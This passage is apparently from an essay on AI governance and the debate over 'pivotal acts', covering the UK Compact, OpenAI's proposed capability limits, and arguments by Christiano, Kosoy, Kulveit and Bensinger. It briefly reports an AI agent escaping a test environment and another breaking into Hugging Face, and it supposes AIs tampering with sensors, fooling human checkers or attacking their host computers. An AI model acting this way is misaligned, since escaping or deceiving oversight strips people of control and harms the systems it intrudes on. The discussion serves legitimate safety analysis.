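The Compact would involve many states, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, would offer its expertise to other countries. The promise that people can "step in" is close to Idea A, but the announcement does not specify who would step in or how. It includes no limit on how capable an AI may become and no penalty for a country or company that ignores the Compact. In its present form, the Compact could make accidents rarer and easier to detect, but it would not stop a determined developer from building an unaligned AGI.

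Even this may be hard to agree on. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI), relays a Politico report that Burnham will have to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. The G20 also works by consensus, so a single reluctant member can weaken or block a text. Britain is not setting an example with its own laws, because it plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

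On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

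This comes closer than the Compact to restricting what labs may build, and the labs would restrict themselves rather than one another's hardware. By its own account, OpenAI responded to an agent's escape from a test environment by suspending work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost". It argues that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. A lab that refused to sign would gain an advantage each time the others paused.

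OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* does not propose halting AI development either, and says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". MIRI wants governments to stop developers before they reach superintelligence, whereas OpenAI wants developers to approach it in stages.

Critch might reply that nobody should expect any one of these proposals to be sufficient, because different institutions contribute different parts of the process. OpenAI could supply a way of measuring progress, Britain could supply inspectors and a place to negotiate, and MIRI has drafted rules for governments to adopt. But the proposals do not yet fit together, since their backers disagree about whether anyone should be building superintelligence. Neither Britain nor OpenAI has explained what to do about a developer that refuses to take part, the problem that led Yudkowsky to the idea of pivotal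 acts.

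## Christiano and Kulveit: reducing the risk without one decisive act

Critch relied on many institutions to stop developers who refuse to cooperate, while Christiano considered how much safer aligned AI could make the world even if some of those developers carried on. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* appeared on 19 June 2022, two weeks after "AGI Ruin", and three of its 27 disagreements deal directly with pivotal acts. He gives each only one paragraph, so other people did most of the work of testing his arguments later, in comments and reviews.

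### What aligned AI could do without a pivotal act

Christiano thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is a threat, and using up the free energy that an unaligned AI might use to grow. No single contribution would have to be decisive. He thinks looking for a decisive one leads people to tell unrealistic stories about the future and to expect the wrong things from AI labs.

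This works only if aligned AIs become useful before an unaligned one becomes unstoppable. Christiano expects them to, because he expects AI to improve gradually. In his view, AIs that improve AI will do research and development much as humans do, with no threshold at which their progress suddenly accelerates. He thinks they will suggest ideas, spot problems and propose changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps. If he is right, the first AI able to contribute much to alignment might already be able to take over. He makes the same argument against weak pivotal acts.

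Gradual progress can still be fast. In the comments, Christiano guessed there was about a 15 per cent chance of a "singularity" (an explosion of AI-driven change) by 2030, and about 40 per cent by 2040. One commenter replied that anyone who put the chance for 2030 at 50 per cent should expect less progress on alignment, less help from governments, and a greater chance of one project pulling ahead.

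Faster alignment research also helps little if the rest of AI research speeds up just as much. Suppose that at today's pace alignment would take 20 years and dangerous AGI would take 10. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment takes 10 years and AGI takes 5, so the solution still comes too late. If AI makes alignment research four times as fast and other AI research only twice as fast, both take 5 years.

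In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, gives a reason to fear the less favourable case. Developers train AIs on tasks with clear measures of success, and success may be much easier to define in AI research than in alignment research. For example, a faster program is easy to recognise, but researchers have no agreed test of whether a superintelligence would be safe. Christiano accepts that AI assistance would not eliminate the alignment problem. He argues only that it would advance both kinds of research, so self-improvement need not quickly become lethal.

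### Checking what the AI proposes

AIs can help with alignment only if people can tell good proposals from bad ones. Christiano expects this to be much easier than inventing good proposals.

For example, a person might have to try about a thousand primes to find the two prime factors of 62,615,533 by hand. Someone given the answer, 7,907 and 7,919, can check it with one multiplication, so they could use an answer from an AI without trusting the AI.

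Alignment proposals are harder to check. In a footnote, Christiano lists difficulties that his group had described in an earlier report. An AI might tamper with its sensors in ways that people could not recognise even after a very long examination. An AI that learns from human judgements will eventually learn to reproduce human errors. Some harmful actions might have no consequences that people could recognise for many years. Christiano therefore has no general method of checking, but he disputes Yudkowsky's certainty that checking must fail.

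One approach is to divide an AI's work into small steps and have people check each step separately, so that the AI has fewer opportunities to mislead them. Kosoy doubts that this would work for the kind of research needed to defend against unaligned AI. Checking steps separately suits formal proofs, in which each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. But readers may need to learn a new way of thinking to follow a complex informal argument, and they cannot do that from a fragment. An AI that failed to fool the checkers might also attack the computer it was running on.

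Christiano's claim is easier to defend for research than for a plan like burning all GPUs. Researchers can test an idea on a small system and drop it if it fails, but nobody can rehearse destroying the world's GPUs. This supports his preference for many small contributions, although a test on a weak AI may not show how a much stronger one would behave.

### Using up the free energy

Another commenter doubted that aligned AIs would use up all the free energy, because people would hold them back. Their owners might not trust even a supposedly aligned AI to redesign itself or secure their nuclear weapons, while an AI that had escaped human control would not need anyone's trust. Some defences might also be illegal or politically impossible. The commenter imagined protective nanobots, microscopic machines that would have to spread through the environment and across borders, harming wildlife, to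 stop hostile ones.

The commenter's last example was an AI that removes all the oxygen from the atmosphere. No human wants to do this, so aligned AIs cannot use up the opportunity by taking it first. They would have to prevent the attack, which might be far harder than carrying it out because defenders have to protect every point an attacker could choose. Another commenter concluded that in such cases only something like a pivotal act might make up for the defenders' disadvantage.

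Software is a more promising case, because once its owner has fixed a flaw, no AI can exploit it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing therefore resembles what Christiano had in mind. Anthropic did not need power over anyone to start it, and the organisations that secured their software through it had their own reasons to take part. But the project deals with only one kind of free energy, and plenty of that kind remains. In July, three months after the project began, an OpenAI agent was still able to break into Hugging Face.

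### When small improvements add up

One reader of Christiano's list accepted that people could make the world safer gradually, but argued that the world must eventually become safe from any single system that starts to outpace the rest. If AIs improve very quickly, a small difference in their rates of improvement soon becomes a large difference in power. Over five years, an AI that doubles its abilities every five months will double them twelve times, while one that takes six months will double them ten times, so the faster AI will end up four times as capable. The reader thought every proposal that could protect the world from such a system looked much like a pivotal act.

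Another participant replied that it is hard to outgrow everyone else for long. Trade makes growth much easier, but it also enriches the other side. The carmaker Tesla increased its revenue by about 50 per cent a year for a decade, but it started with a tiny share of the market and would have to slow down as it approached the size of the whole market. This argument is reassuring about an AI that has to buy what it needs, but less so about one that can steal computing power and copy itself.

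Christiano replied that the argument from unequal growth to the need for a pivotal act requires several more steps. Modest work could make alignment easier or slow the deployment of unaligned AI, and modest changes in governance could lower the annual risk. He thought people could plausibly achieve more than one year of delay per year of work, even without help from AI.

If each year of work postpones disaster by at least one year, disaster never arrives as long as the work continues at that rate. Suppose that disaster is five years away. If each year of work postpones it by 0.8 years, the remaining time shrinks by 0.2 years every year, so disaster arrives after 25 years. If each year of work postpones it by 1.2 years, the remaining time grows. Christiano also pointed out that the delay does not have to be long if people use it to solve alignment.

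Whether modest work is enough depends on how the risk changes over time. The table shows humanity's chance of survival under three invented patterns of annual risk.

| Risk of catastrophe in each year | Survival after 10 years | After 50 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, then half as much each year (4%, 2%, 1% ...) | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 8% divided by the number of the year (8%, 4%, 2.7%, 2% ...) | 79% | 69% | 55% |
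| 2% every year | 82% | 36% | almost 0% |

When the risk halves every year, humanity has about an 85 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and no single year's progress is decisive. If the first halving came a year late, that chance would drop to 78 per cent. Delays to later halvings would lower it less. A constant annual risk of 2 per cent is much safer at first but eventually fatal. In the middle row, the risk falls towards zero, but so slowly that the chance of survival does too.

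The reader was therefore right that the world has to become safe in the end, but it can do so without one decisive step. Gradual work is enough if it quickly reduces the annual risk towards zero. If it only holds the risk at a low level, a dangerous pivotal act could offer a better chance of survival. Suppose an act has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise ends the risk for good. Humanity's chance of survival is then 80 per cent, which is worse than under the first pattern but better than under a constant 2 per cent annual risk lasting 12 years or more.

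### How states would react

Christiano's remaining objection to pivotal acts is that many require a decisive strategic advantage, which states would see as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a lab to take over the world covertly, how strongly governments would respond to that possibility, and how "toxic" such a plan is. He also finds it odd to prefer this route to ordinary politics, since a lab would first have to build an AI powerful enough to destroy the world if its alignment failed.

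Commenters disagreed about how well governments would respond, drawing mainly on the COVID-19 pandemic. One pointed out that early responses had ranged from highly incompetent to quite competent, so failure was not inevitable. This commenter also thought that states might take AI more seriously than the pandemic, which had not threatened their power and had sometimes increased it. Another replied that the pandemic had been an easier problem because governments had experience of similar diseases, cheap measures such as good masks were available, and the virus could not plan a counterattack.

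A strong reaction from governments would weaken the case for a pivotal act in another way. Governments alert and powerful enough to stop a lab from seizing control may also be able to stop a careless lab from building an unaligned AGI, which would make the seizure unnecessary. But they might recognise an attempt to seize power much sooner than they recognised carelessness, in which case they would block the pivotal act and miss the danger it was meant to prevent.

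### Kulveit's objection to the concept

Jan Kulveit thought the idea of a pivotal act distorted people's thinking even when they used the term correctly. In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, he complained that it drew an artificial line between pivotal acts and all others. In Arbital's card game, a card that raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent is not pivotal. Forty such cards would raise it to 90 per cent, but someone looking only for pivotal cards would pass over them all.

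Kulveit also thought the concept encouraged people to look for heroic deeds. In his view, it replaces the vague and complicated problem of reducing the risk from AI with the neat problem of finding a single act that ends that risk, and people can then invent vivid stories about nanobots destroying GPUs. He suspected that the neat problem was harder, and challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

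Kulveit's model of safety was a nuclear power plant, where engineers intervene at many points and add layers of defence so that failures do not spread. If a plant has four independent layers and each stops 90 per cent of the failures that reach it, one failure in 10,000 gets through. If one layer were removed, still only one in 1,000 would get through. Kulveit accepted that heroism sometimes works, and that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. He claimed only that most safety comes from other measures.

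Rob Bensinger called these "extremely general objections". He argued that a rule that complex systems rarely depend on one decisive act cannot show whether AGI is an exception, and that people who relied on the rule in an exceptional case would die. He also thought the lack of past pivotal acts was weak evidence, because AGI would be a new kind of event whose effects would depend on facts about computer science and how engineers work, which a general rule leaves out. He suspected that people who avoided specific plans felt more hopeful only because they never had to face the trade-offs.

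Kulveit protested that Bensinger had turned "mostly" into "never". Bensinger was still right that the general rule settles little, but he needed evidence that AGI is an exception. He argued elsewhere that an AI that excels at physics could probably learn chemistry and biology too, because the same kinds of thinking work in all three. This is a good reason to expect one AI to have many abilities, but it does not show how quickly those abilities will become dangerous or how far ahead of its rivals that AI will be.

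The power plant is an imperfect model. Safety layers protect a plant only if its owner installs them, and Yudkowsky worries about owners who do not bother. A capable AI might also look for a way through the layers, unlike an ordinary accident. Kulveit partly answered the problem of careless owners by arguing that incentives could push even careless developers toward building aligned systems, because these may perform and sell better, though he did not claim that this would be enough.

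Kulveit gave acts planned as pivotal acts a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution, the same odds that Bensinger gave pivotal processes. Kulveit attributed their disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether change is usually smooth, and partly to how likely each person thought catastrophe was. If an act gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of survival, someone who thinks the chance is otherwise 5 per cent will welcome it, while someone who thinks it is 80 per cent will be horrified. Bensinger rejected the idea that a pivotal act is a desperate gamble and compared it to a specific key for a specific lock.

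They disagreed less about what a plan should achieve. One participant conceded that a single act might not be necessary, but insisted that plans must together bring humanity out of the acute risk period. The same participant warned that many vague plans would not do so even together. Kulveit agreed that it was worth asking what safe outcome a plan should reach.

### Kosoy's "AI defense system"

Kosoy's position lies between the two camps. Like Christiano, Kosoy dislikes the term "pivotal act", because it builds in too many assumptions and leads to unproductive political arguments. Kosoy prefers "AI defense system", meaning a defence against unaligned AI. That term leaves open what form the defence would take but keeps one of Yudkowsky's requirements, that researchers must learn to align an AI capable enough to be useful for that defence.

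Kosoy also thinks a fairly sudden acceleration is plausible, which would leave less time for gradual improvements. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress as a smooth curve that becomes steeper and steeper until it shoots up to infinity at a definite date. In the simplest version, the rate of progress equals the square of the current level, *x*:

*dx/dt* = *x*²

Kosoy suggests there may be two such curves, one for AIs that help human researchers in ordinary ways and one for AIs designed specifically to improve themselves. The second kind starts out worse and attracts little notice until it overtakes the first.

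Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level of AI starts at 0.05 and follows the equation, so it would shoot up in year 20. In year 10, when the level has reached 0.1, a self-improving design catches up, and its rate of progress is five times the square of its level. The level does not jump, but progress becomes five times as fast and the explosion comes in year 12. People who extrapolated from the first ten years would expect ten more years to prepare, but would get two.

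A defence built from gradual improvements would have to be ready before such a change, which might come without warning. Kosoy does not think the world is on course to have one ready in time, and would prefer that developers stop advancing AI capabilities while researchers work on theory and experiment with existing algorithms.
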